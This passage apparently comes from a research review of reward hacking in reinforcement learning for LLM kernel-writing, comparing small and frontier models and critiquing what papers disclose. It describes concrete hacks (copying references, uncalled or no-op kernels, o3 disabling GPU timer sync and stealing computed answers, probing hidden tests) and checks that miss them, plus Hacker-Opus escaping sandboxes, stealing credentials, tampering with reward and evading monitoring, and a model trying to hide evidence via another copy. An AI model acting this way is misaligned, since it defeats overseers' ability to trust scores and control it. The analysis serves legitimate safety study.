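- **The reward.** They settled on its weights after trials with models from 7B to 32B, so the early runs may have used others.
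- **The base model's history.** The 7B model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, while QwQ-32B had been through reinforcement learning of its own.

The last of these could matter a lot. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes experiments on 3B and 4B models, chosen because they predate the routine use of this kind of reinforcement learning. In later models, habits from earlier training could be mistaken for effects of the new training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports this concern, reporting that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through such training, hacked substantially more than its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks.

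QwQ-32B also rarely wrote correct kernels before kernel training. Only 11% of its eight-turn trajectories contained one, so between 1.4% and 11% of all its kernels were correct. If an unchecked hack had worked in 5% of its answers, hacks would have made up between about 31% and 78% of the rewarded answers. Using a larger model may not have been enough to prevent hacking, and the checks probably prevented much of it.

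Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, COVID response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid). They trained networks on each flawed reward and measured performance on the true one. For a given task and reward, they varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

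More capable networks often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In one traffic task, the true goal was short travel times, but the reward was for high average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge onto the highway. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average travel time because the stopped car never reached its destination.

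True performance fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell abruptly at a certain size. Changing other aspects of ability, such as how finely a network could control its actions, produced similar results.

Riverraid was an exception, because greater ability didn't generally lead to hacking there. Pan and colleagues rewarded networks for keeping the plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true goal. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points, though some networks exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level.

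These networks were small and learned each task from scratch. They had no prompt to copy from and no programming idioms to draw on, so the results don't show how readily a language model falls back on familiar code.

### Honest success and the chance of finding a hack

The two claims are about different quantities. Let $h$ be the share of a model's answers that earn reward honestly, and $k$ the share that earn it through a hack. Hacks then make up

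$$\frac{k}{h+k}$$

of the rewarded answers. Baronio and colleagues describe what happens when $h$ is close to zero. Pan and colleagues describe what happens when greater ability raises $k$.

Suppose a model copies the reference in 1% of its answers. If it succeeds honestly in 0.1%, copies make up 91% of the rewarded answers. If honest success rises to 20% and copying stays at 1%, copies make up about 5%. But if greater ability also brings a new hack that works in 20% of answers, the two hacks together make up more than 50% of the rewarded answers.

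Baronio and colleagues should be right about copying, because even a weak model can copy, so extra ability mainly raises honest success. A hack that depends on understanding the timer should behave more like Pan and colleagues' traffic example, since a weak model will rarely produce it. Giving a model the knowledge raises $k$ without making the model larger. Hu and colleagues did this on problems that their models could almost never solve.

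The size of the reward matters too. A half-speed kernel counts as an honest success in this formula, but it gets a lower score than a copy under Kevin's reward. Ability protects against copying only when the model's honest kernels are fast enough to score higher than a copy.

Roth and colleagues ran the cleanest test of what happens when $h$ falls. They planted detectable hacks in Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, and made each game harder in five stages without changing the model. Hacking rose steadily with difficulty in most combinations of model and game. Each rate comes from only ten games, so the true rate behind a measured 50% could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, but the direction was consistent.

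Comparing different models is less informative. Across the twelve models in the main evaluation, the average hacking rate and the win rate without hacks correlate at only about 0.3, or about 0.1 without Gemma 4 31B, the weakest player. Gemma is also the only one of the twelve whose name indicates a size between 7B and 32B. It exploited planted bugs in 36% of its trajectories, about the average for the group, but never opened the hidden solution.

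In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing the expected answer from 2, which was correct, to 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any answer that passed had to be cheating.

More capable models generally cheated more. On one set of altered software tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. *EvilGenie* (2025) also reports that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less. On its ambiguous problems, o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate, although there were only nine such problems.

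Honest success was impossible in Zhong and colleagues' tests, so the differences must come from $k$, which depends on willingness as well as skill. Their prompt experiments show how much willingness matters, because the model's skill stayed the same while the prompt changed. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report flawed tests.

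Countdown-Code comes closest to a training experiment that varies only model size. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models with reinforcement learning alone, and only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six, including 8B models, got better at the puzzle.

The pattern changed after fine-tuning on worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained hacks. Model family and training data then mattered at least as much as size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in more than 96% of their answers in the final evaluation, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. But Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all, and Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% when hacks made up 5% or more of its examples.

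Khalifa and colleagues also found that hacking took hold when honest performance stalled or fell. A stall fits the explanation by Baronio and colleagues, but some models gave up correct solutions they had already been producing, so lack of ability can't fully explain the hacking. A hack that works every time earns more reward on average than an honest method that works most of the time, so training will favor the hack.

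The best comparison of model sizes for kernels comes from Woo and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 models without kernel training. Larger models did much better on Level 1, but the share of Level 2 tasks with any valid answer barely changed, at 38% for 8B, 40% for 14B and 36% for 32B. The larger models were just as likely to leave part of a fusion task to PyTorch.

| Work | What varied | What stayed the same | Effect on hacking |
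|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | Model size, along with checks and tasks | The general task of writing CUDA kernels | Wholesale copying at 7B, partial fallbacks in stronger models |
| Pan and colleagues | Network size | Task and reward | True performance fell in five of nine cases |
| Roth and colleagues | Difficulty of the game | Model and available hacks | Usually rose with difficulty |
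| Zhong and colleagues | Finished models of different ability | Impossible tasks | Generally rose with ability, but fell in newer Claude models |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Open models of different sizes and families | Puzzle, reward and training | No consistent effect of size |
| Woo and colleagues | Qwen3 at 8B, 14B and 32B | Tasks and check, with no kernel training | Valid answers on Level 2 stayed near 38% |

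A direct test would be to train several sizes of one model family on the same kernel tasks, without checks, and count both honest successes and hacks. Liu and colleagues came close with their 8B and 14B models, but they published a hacking curve for only one of them.

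## Checking what the reports disclose and what they leave out

The kernel projects reported their hacks in unusual detail, which is one argument for relying on them. However, each project provided a different kind of detail, and none published enough to trace a hack through training. The missing hacking curve for Dr. Kernel's 8B model is one of several gaps that limit what outsiders can conclude.

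### What each project published

| Project | Published about hacks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin, Baronio and colleagues | Three code excerpts, each with the rule that answered it, and a description of partial fallbacks | No counts |
| AutoTriton, Li and colleagues | Counts of answers without a kernel, with and without the label rule, and examples of an uncalled kernel and a partial fallback | No counts of those two hacks |
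| TritonRL, Woo and colleagues | A breakdown of invalid answers by type, scores with and without the check, five examples of invalid code, and the judge's full instructions | The breakdown covers only Level 1 |
| Dr. Kernel, Liu and colleagues | A hacking rate over training for the 14B model, code examples, and the environment that contains the check | No rate for the run without the check |

Code excerpts are valuable because readers can check a report's claims against them. The example that Woo and colleagues label "hardcoded output" hardcodes nothing, which readers could not have discovered from a description alone.

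Kevin's excerpts also show how one of its rules could have rejected honest code. Baronio and colleagues gave no reward to code that contained `pass`, which stopped the inheritance hack. But one of their tasks describes its `forward` method as the "Forward pass of the model". If the rule also searched comments, an honest kernel that kept this description would have scored 0. The paper doesn't explain how the search worked or how much honest code the rules rejected.

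The breakdown by Woo and colleagues covers ten answers to each of the 100 Level 1 tasks. It separates code with no Triton kernel from code whose kernel doesn't do the required work, but it doesn't separate uncalled kernels from partial fallbacks. They published no such breakdown for Level 2, where their check rejected far more of the apparent successes.

Liu and colleagues report the hacking rate in three sentences and a chart. They measured it on KernelBench tasks, which they used for evaluation, so the chart doesn't show how often the model hacked its training tasks.

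Kevin's and Dr. Kernel's developers tracked other things more closely. Baronio and colleagues plotted Kevin's odd opening phrases, which became more common about 15 steps before its output turned into nonsense. Liu and colleagues plotted four measures of training stability for four versions of their method. In both projects, the check ran on the model's answers during training, so recording how many it rejected at each step would have taken almost no extra work.

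### What open weights made possible

Li and colleagues released AutoTriton, which let two outside teams measure the hacks that remained in it and also allowed a test of the developers' own scores. Li and colleagues report that AutoTriton solved 68% of Level 1 tasks and 88% of Level 2 tasks in ten attempts. Woo and colleagues, with their check turned off, got 87% and 94%, although both teams used the same Triton version of KernelBench.

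The prompts differed, which could explain the 19-point gap on Level 1. Another possible explanation is that Li and colleagues gave no credit to answers without a Triton kernel, while Woo and colleagues' unchecked score included those answers. The papers don't give enough detail to tell.

The difference is reversed for KernelLLM, which Li and colleagues list at 52% on Level 1 and 34% on Level 2, while Woo and colleagues got 34% and 4% with the check off. A model's score can evidently differ by 30 points between two set-ups before anyone checks for hacks, so a hacking rate means little unless the prompt and test software are reported with it.

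Kevin's weights are also public, but the other three teams have not published a count of its hacks. Li and colleagues tested Kevin only for correctness and speed, and report that it solved 88% of Level 1 tasks and 86% of Level 2 tasks in ten attempts. Woo and colleagues promised code and datasets for TritonRL but did not mention weights, so the evidence on how often their model hacks comes entirely from their own tests.

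An outside team doesn't always need a model's weights to check its results. Woo and colleagues also ran their check on Claude 3.7, whose weights are closed, and it lowered the model's score from 73% to 63% on Level 1 and from 65% to 14% on Level 2. But they couldn't compare Claude with its base model or retrain that base model under a different check, as they did with AutoTriton.

Even open weights reveal little about what happened during training. Outsiders need logs of the model's answers or copies of the model saved along the way to study that, and none of the four papers mentions releasing either.

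### What is missing

| Missing information | What the authors provide instead | How an outsider could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate and run length for Kevin's 7B model | The word "frequent" | Only by repeating the experiment |
| The step at which each hack first appeared | Nothing | By rerunning Dr. Kernel's training without the check |
| Repeated runs with the same settings | One run per setting | By rerunning the training |
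| The model's reasoning before a hacked answer | Code alone | By sampling the finished AutoTriton, though not for answers from its training |
| Share of rewarded answers that were undetected hacks | Error rates for TritonRL's judge on Level 1 | By reading a random sample of rewarded answers |

These gaps are in the preprints, except that the judge's error rates come from the later version of the TritonRL paper. Baronio and colleagues also published a later version of their paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

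Baronio and colleagues write that limited computing power and slow training ruled out more exhaustive experiments, which accounts for some of the gaps. But those limits don't explain why they left out the length of the 7B run, which they must have known.

Small differences between single runs are hard to interpret without repeated runs. Woo and colleagues tried six weights for correctness when they gave the same reward to a whole answer instead of scoring the plan and code separately. As the weight rose from 0 to 1, the share of Level 1 tasks solved went from 65% to 68%, 68%, 70%, 75% and then 70%. With 100 tasks, each figure has a standard error of between 4 and 5 points, so much of this variation could be chance.

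AutoTriton's rise in missing kernels is too large to dismiss in this way. But in another run, the model might have learned to write kernels without calling them instead of leaving them out, and the count of missing kernels would have stayed low.

The last gap in the table is the most serious. A model can switch to hacks that the check accepts, so the only way to know whether it has stopped hacking is to look at answers that passed.

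This wouldn't take much work. If experts read $n$ randomly chosen rewarded answers and find no hacks, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 100 clean answers would put the rate below about 3%, and 300 would put it below about 1%. Woo and colleagues' comparison with human experts used only 22 kernels.

### Who gains from a high or low count

Researchers who introduce a new check benefit when earlier models appear to cheat. Woo and colleagues promise Triton code "Without Cheating" in their title, and Liu and colleagues promise reinforcement learning "Done Right" in theirs. Both teams tested AutoTriton under rules they had chosen and found that their own models did better.

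Reports can emphasize some results over others. To show that their verification prevents hacking, Woo and colleagues cite TritonRL's small drop on Level 1 but not the default model's much larger drop on Level 2. They printed both results in the same table, so a careful reader can find the less flattering one.

Competitors' descriptions of each other also need checking. Liu and colleagues say that Kevin was limited to a dataset of 280 samples, but that total includes 100 evaluation tasks as well as the 180 training tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that Kevin scored well partly because it had trained on 90% of the evaluation data. That is right for Levels 1 and 2, but Kevin trained on none of Level 3, so the figure for the whole benchmark is 72%. Readers can correct both statements because Baronio and colleagues published their task split.

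Authors have the opposite incentive when they report their own model's performance, since every hack they miss counts as a success. The 88% that Li and colleagues report for AutoTriton on Level 2 probably includes many partial fallbacks, because Woo and colleagues found almost no valid solutions there. This may not be bad faith, since overlooking hacks probably inflated their competitors' scores too.

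Results that weaken a paper's own case deserve more weight. Li and colleagues reported that their model had found a way around their rule. Liu and colleagues retested Dr. Kernel against `torch.compile`, PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically and is much harder to beat than ordinary PyTorch. The share of Level 2 answers that were at least 1.2 times as fast as the baseline fell from 25.6% to 1.9% for the 14B model and from 28.6% to 3.6% for GPT-5.

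The same set of results contains an error that others could fix if they had the raw data. For the 8B model on Level 1, Liu and colleagues report that 1.5% of answers were at least 1.5 times as fast as the baseline and 8.4% were at least twice as fast. This is impossible, because every answer in the second group also belongs in the first. The 8.4% matches the model's figure against ordinary PyTorch, so it is probably a copying mistake.

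### Whether "unusual" is fair

The word implies a comparison, and the most relevant one is with frontier developers, who describe each new model's tests and risks in a system card published alongside it. None of the four kernel papers compares its reporting with a system card, so the claim that their authors disclosed more than frontier developers do remains unproven.

Testing it would mean searching 2025 and 2026 system cards for the same kinds of evidence: hacking rates during training, examples of hacked answers, and environments that others can run. A general statement that a model sometimes hacked its reward would be less informative than AutoTriton's counts. But a developer that published rates from several stages of training would disclose more than Baronio and colleagues did about Kevin.

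Tests of finished frontier models can't substitute for this. Woo and colleagues' results for Claude 3.7 show how the model behaved on their prompts, but not whether it learned the behavior from a reward.

For now, it is fair to call the code examples and Dr. Kernel's release detailed, but not the counts, which cover only some of the hacks and often only one model or level.

### What a kernel-training report should contain

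An outsider could judge a project much better if its developers published:

- The number of each kind of hack at every training step, including in abandoned runs. For Kevin's 7B model, readers have only the word "frequent".
- The same counts from a run without the check. Liu and colleagues trained such a model but reported only its performance.
- Repeated runs for the main comparisons. AutoTriton's counts come from a single run of each version.
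- An expert reading of randomly chosen rewarded answers at each level of difficulty. The error rates for TritonRL's judge cover only Level 1.
- Some complete hacked answers, with the prompt, the reasoning, the model's name and the training step. Woo and colleagues attribute three of their examples only to "baseline models".
- Scores with and without hacks, with partial fallbacks counted separately. Otherwise, a figure like AutoTriton's 88% is hard to interpret.
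- The exact prompts and test software, plus the model's weights from before and after reinforcement learning. Without the first two, the 19-point gap between AutoTriton's Level 1 scores has no clear explanation, and without the weights, nobody outside the project can check TritonRL's hacking rate.

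## Deciding whether the findings carry over to frontier training

The closest comparison comes from Tehrani and colleagues at Makora, who used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 to write Triton kernels, a task close to the one given to AutoTriton, TritonRL and Dr. Kernel. Their paper lists six types of hack, which readers can compare with those of much smaller models.

### GPT-5 on the same task

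The main run trained GPT-5 on 1,000 problems from public PyTorch code and tested it on an extended KernelBench of 264 problems. Training raised the share of problems it solved in one attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%. The share on which it beat PyTorch's compiler rose from 14.8% to 21.8%.

A wrong answer earned 0. With the default settings, a correct one earned

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - 0.8)}}$$

where $s$ is the speedup over compiled PyTorch. The formula keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but it has the same weakness as Kevin's. Suppose ordinary PyTorch runs at 0.8x the speed of the compiled version. A copy of the reference then earns 0.50, and a genuine kernel that takes twice as long as the copy earns 0.40. The gap is narrower than Kevin's 1.3 against 0.8, but the copy still wins.

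This incentive remains despite GPT-5's greater ability. After training, only about 28% of its correct kernels beat the compiler. For the rest, code that just ran the compiled reference would have earned at least as much reward if no check had caught it.

This was a specialized run on top of a finished model, though, and the far larger run that produced GPT-5 may have been very different. It is also unclear which model produced the hacks. Tehrani and colleagues list six types they "have observed" without naming a model or giving a rate for any type. They had also tried training Qwen models of 4B, 8B and 32B, but the hacks most likely came from GPT-5, since the paper is mainly about training it.

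### Six hacks and their counterparts

Makora's first defence is a static reachability analysis, which examines the code without running it. The analysis finds every kernel, then starts at the class the evaluation calls and follows each name there through the rest of the code. If it never reaches a kernel, the reward is 0. Code that passes goes to a judge, which is also GPT-5. The judge's prompt lists the known types of hack and includes a label for unknown ones.

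The table lists the six types beside the nearest cases from 7B to 32B models. The last two columns show the results of applying the published rules of Makora's analysis and KernelGym's launch check, assuming the code contains no other kernel.

| Type | What the code does | Nearest case at 7B to 32B | Reachability analysis | Launch check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operator it should replace | Copied references at 7B, plain PyTorch at 8B | Rejected | Rejected |
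| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a kernel | None with a known author | Accepted | Accepted |
| No-op kernel | Adds zeros or multiplies by ones | None | Accepted | Accepted |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | None | Accepted | Accepted |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the kernel behind a condition that never lets it run | The 8B example that branches on `self.training`; more loosely, try/except at 7B | Accepted | Rejected |
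| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it | AutoTriton, 8B | Rejected | Rejected |

The reachability analysis stops only two of the six. It misses a third, a kernel behind a condition that never holds, because that kernel still counts as reachable. A launch check catches it by recording that the kernel didn't run. Neither check catches the other three, so Makora depends on its judge for those. Tehrani and colleagues give no error rate for the judge, and since it is the same model as the one being trained, the two may share blind spots.

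Three of the types therefore have reasonably close counterparts in 7B or 8B models. In the other three, the code runs a kernel that contributes nothing, and no report attributes any of these three types to an identified model in this size range.

Greater ability does not explain that difference well, because an identity kernel, which only copies a tensor, is among the easiest to write. Such a kernel is useful only when a check requires one to run. AutoTriton had no such check, so it could leave its kernels uncalled. Dr. Kernel had one, but on fusion tasks a partial fallback earns a higher reward than an identity kernel, because the fallback replaces a light operation that PyTorch would otherwise run, while an identity kernel adds a step.

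One of GPT-5's examples may not be reward hacking. The code computes a final layer, ignores the kernel's result, and returns something else. Tehrani and colleagues mention that some original KernelBench problems contained redundant operations, and a faithful translation of such a problem would look much like this.

None of the six types of hack fools the timer, saves answers or changes tensor sizes. On this task, the published hacks of a frontier model are about as simple as those of an 8B model. This may be partly because the defences are designed to detect kernels that do no work. Tehrani and colleagues describe no separate check on timing, so a subtler timing hack could have gone unnoticed.

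### Partial fallbacks in larger models

Partial fallbacks, the most common shortcut in mid-sized models, have no separate category in Makora's list. They might count as "baseline kernels" or as honest work.

Woo and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they applied the same check to large general models and small ones. On Level 2, Claude 3.7 produced at least one valid answer in ten attempts on 34% of tasks, DeepSeek-R1 on 31% and GPT-OSS 120B on 39%. The three Qwen3 models, from 8B to 32B, ranged from 36% to 40%. With 100 tasks per model, differences of this size could be chance, so model size, from 8B to 685B parameters, had no visible effect on how many tasks got a valid answer.

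None of these models had received kernel training, so the result is evidence that they share a default behavior, not that they respond to reward in the same way.

A second comparison includes trained models. Liu and colleagues measured Level 2 answers against ordinary PyTorch and then against compiled PyTorch, which trivial changes usually can't beat:

| Model | As fast as ordinary PyTorch | As fast as compiled PyTorch |
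|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 22.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 20.5% |
| Dr. Kernel, 14B | 49.2% | 23.5% |
| Dr. Kernel, 8B | 46.0% | 20.6% |

Each model lost between 52% and 59% of its successes. If trivial optimization were mainly a problem with small models, GPT-5 and Claude should have lost much less. The measure is rough, because a well-made fused kernel can also run slower than the compiler's version.

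### When the model can see the scorer

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, describes a far more elaborate hack on a different kernel task in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write a fast Triton kernel. The code o3 wrote searched the running program for the right answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The code also turned off the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU, so the work seemed to take almost no time.

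Nobody has reported a hack like this from the mid-sized kernel models. Ability may not explain the difference, because GPT-5 is newer than o3 but its listed hacks are much cruder.

The environments probably explain much of this. METR found that o3's hacking was concentrated in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that o3 hacked more there because it could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. RE-Bench tasks are also harder than METR's other tasks and use different supporting software, so visibility may not be the only cause. A model that submits a kernel without seeing the test code, as in the Kevin project, has far less information about how to bypass the tests.

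In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, 7B to 14B models exploited a test program after learning how it worked, which also suggests that access to information matters. But those models received descriptions of the tricks, while o3 had to turn the code it saw into a working exploit, which may well require more ability.

METR also ran into partial fallbacks in a task that permits only a small set of PyTorch operations. Models often used forbidden operations and scored very well. METR left this task out of its list of hacking cases because it couldn't tell whether the models had learned a strategy or had forgotten the rule. So even with frontier models, a forbidden PyTorch call doesn't show that the model intended to cheat.

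### The case for transfer

In kernel training, the central flaw is in the environment. A copy of the reference passes the correctness test no matter which model submits it, and the group-normalized advantage doesn't depend on model size either. On this view, training small models is a low-compute way to find flaws that would affect any model.

The overlap between GPT-5's hacks and those of 7B and 8B models supports the argument. But in the puzzle experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight open models learned to exploit the same flaw without examples. Whether a model learns a hack in training therefore depends partly on its habits and abilities, as well as on the flaw.

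### The case against

One objection is that frontier runs are longer and cover many more kinds of task. A hack is more likely to appear in a longer run. One with a one-in-a-million chance per answer had about a 2% chance of appearing in Kevin's whole run, but it would appear about ten times in 10 million answers from the same environment.

Training on more environments can cancel this out for any one flaw. If the flawed environment supplied only one in 1,000 of those 10 million answers, that would be 10,000 answers, about half as many as Kevin's run produced. But each added environment may have flaws of its own.

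Frontier developers do have such environments. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic assembled 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They trained a model in the class of Claude Opus, Anthropic's line of large models, on these environments, and it learned to hack them.

That result also bears on the objection that frontier developers use hardened graders. The experiment was meant to resemble a training run without Anthropic's usual prevention and detection, so an ordinary run should have less hacking. Qi and colleagues nonetheless say that the industry has no general solution to reward hacking. In a 2026 assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misconduct.

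Frontier projects aren't always better hardened against reward hacking than smaller ones. Makora's GPT-5 run used checks similar to TritonRL's, with fixed rules followed by a model judge. METR had designed its tasks to resist cheating and tried them on people and AI agents, but o3 still found ways around them.

The objection that smaller models hack because they can't do the task is harder to answer. Kevin's 7B predecessor may have copied PyTorch because it could hardly write CUDA, and a frontier model has less need to copy. GPT-5 solved 43.7% of the test problems before Makora trained it, so its honest answers had a much better chance of earning reward from the start than the 7B model's did.

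o3's behaviour shows that inability isn't the only route to hacking. After o3 had planned the kernel hack, METR asked ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. An answer given afterwards is weak evidence of what led to the plan, but METR had something better. OpenAI ran METR's classifier over the private reasoning from 2,752 queries to o3. METR then read a sample and confirmed that the flagged reasoning discussed the hacks.

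Task difficulty may still have contributed, since o3 hacked mostly on hard tasks. But a model that can identify a hack as unwanted may need a different remedy from one that can't do the task. Worked examples gave AutoTriton a way to earn reward without hacking. They might not help much with a model that already has a legitimate solution available but takes the shortcut anyway.

### Whether training will find a given flaw

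The claim that these findings carry over to frontier training could mean four things: that frontier models will exploit a given flaw during training, that they will do so as often as mid-sized models, that the hack will take the same form, and that hacking will spread into wider misconduct. The kernel projects provide good evidence for the first when the flaw is easy to exploit, as when a model can copy the reference or write a kernel that is never called.

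The findings don't show that models will exploit flaws that are harder to find. The Kevin paper doesn't report any model exploiting the recycled-output bug, so a developer with a similar bug can't conclude that a model would learn to exploit it during training.

A developer can't conclude that the findings won't carry over to frontier training. If a small model exploits a flaw, larger models may exploit it too, since they can usually write the same few lines of code. A small model's failure to exploit a flaw is much less informative, because a stronger model may find a hack that the small one couldn't write. For example, o3 might hack an environment in its first training step even if an 8B model hadn't done so in 300.

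The warning isn't certain either, because a stronger model may earn more by writing genuine kernels. In Makora's formula, a genuine kernel that runs twice as fast as the compiled baseline earns a reward of 0.77, compared with 0.55 for code that only matches the baseline. Whether a frontier model falls back on PyTorch would then depend on how often it can write kernels that fast.

### How often it will happen

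Hacking rates from the kernel projects shouldn't be used to predict rates in frontier training, because the rates can differ widely even between two mid-sized models of similar skill. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the open research group EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, both models found exploits in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

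Hacking rates for a single frontier model vary just as much across tasks. METR detected hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, hacking was more than 43 times as common, or at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

These figures may be too low. METR compared its two methods for finding suspicious runs, using data from an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together the methods found five real hacks, but one missed two of them and the other missed one.

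The wording of the prompt can have a large effect on reward hacking or almost none. In METR's tests, telling o3 to solve a task in the intended way or not to cheat made almost no difference, and it planned a hack in most of its 20 attempts. When the prompt said the work would help scientists with real research, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project from a training course, also found that clearer instructions didn't help. But an instruction describing the situation in more detail reduced hacked runs from 10 in 10 to 3 in 10. With so few runs, the true rate after the change could be from about 7% to 65%.

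Tasks that reward speed seem especially prone to hacking, which is one reason to expect some similarity with kernel training. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports results from GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up existing code. A detector based on GPT-5 classed an average of 30% of frontier models' attempts as hacks. Correctness tests caught many of these, but hacks that the tests missed still made up 18% of all attempts.

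The similarity between the 18% and the 10% that Liu and colleagues found for AutoTriton on Level 1 means little, because the tasks and the definitions of a hack differ.

The treatment of detected hacks can change a result even more than the detection itself. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, and its estimate depended on how it scored those runs:

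| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust estimate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

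AutoTriton's Level 2 score fell from 94% to 1% for a related reason. In both cases, counting a hack as a failure can understate ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, while counting the hack as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The kernel projects show how much a scoring rule can change a score, but they don't provide a correction factor for frontier models.

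### What form it will take

Frontier models' hacks are most like those of mid-sized models when the task and the access are the same. In Makora's GPT-5 run and the 8B projects, the models all had to write a Triton class, and the reported hacks all avoided the work of writing a useful kernel. o3 had more access in METR's tasks, and its hacks targeted the scorer.

GPT-5.6 Sol's hacks resemble o3's more than AutoTriton's. In one case, METR found that the model had used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. These hacks depend on several rounds of interaction with a test system. Dr. Kernel also had several turns, but it received only the feedback that KernelGym returned.

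A direct test would be to run a 32B model and a frontier model on the same kernel task twice, once with the scorer's code visible and once with it hidden. If the smaller model also began to attack the timer when it could see the code, access would explain most of the difference. If only the frontier model did, ability would be the better explanation. None of the kernel projects made this comparison.

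The smaller projects may be more informative about what happens after developers add a check. Models could still earn reward with kernels they never called under AutoTriton's label rule, and with trivial kernels under Dr. Kernel's launch check. METR expected a similar response from frontier models and cited OpenAI's finding that training against one kind of exploit can lead to cleverer cheating that is hard for a monitor to detect.

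METR recommends using a monitor to find flaws and then repairing the scoring function, instead of only punishing the model. Kevin's developers did this with the recycled-output bug. Their repair worked for every submission, while a penalty would have worked only on the cases a check recognized.

A drop in detected hacks is hard to interpret at either scale. Dr. Kernel's 14B model could have switched to trivial kernels as its count fell. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had evidently been able to notice and report it. If future models showed much less of it, METR would want evidence that they hadn't just learned to avoid detection.

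However, the kernel papers report nothing comparable to the incidents that partly underlie METR's concern about GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. A model can switch from uncalled kernels to trivial ones without trying to conceal anything, because training reinforces whatever still earns reward.

### Whether hacking spreads into wider misconduct

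None of the four main kernel papers reports testing whether its models behaved worse on anything other than kernels. The best evidence for the claim comes from Hacker-Opus, an Opus-class model that Qi and colleagues trained on hackable environments.

In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked another organization's systems even after describing them as real. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave advice on biological weapons when a grader would reward that advice. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorized attack in these tests.

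Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader and no way to raise its score through misconduct. Its reasoning was strongly aimed at satisfying the grader, but Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage, or a pursuit of reward beyond the current task. They interpret this as reward-seeking confined to the task at hand, and warn that ordinary behavioural tests would barely reveal the problem.

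Comparing Hacker-Opus with its starting checkpoint can't fully separate the effect of hacking from the effect of much more reinforcement learning. A closer comparison would be a model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same environments. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor for real incidents.

Of its own incidents, Anthropic is most worried by one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while claiming in its reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated. Anthropic found similar biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate didn't rise during training, and it couldn't identify a single root cause. This doesn't contradict the Hacker-Opus result, since biased reasoning and reward hacking are different behaviours, but it is a reason not to attribute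 every such incident to hacked rewards.

The kernel results don't establish that the smaller models were seeking reward in this sense, since training can make a hack common without that intent. The models also had few chances to do wider harm, because they could only submit code for a narrow task.

Liu and colleagues have already trained the two 8B models needed for a first test, one with the launch check and one without it. Researchers could give both models unrelated tasks, some with a visible grader that rewards misconduct and some with no grader, and compare them with the fine-tuned model that both runs started from. If the model trained without the check behaved worse, reward hacking would be a likely cause. If neither model behaved worse than the fine-tuned one, the result would be only weak evidence about frontier models, because an 8B model may be unable to carry out the long attacks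 that exposed Hacker-Opus.
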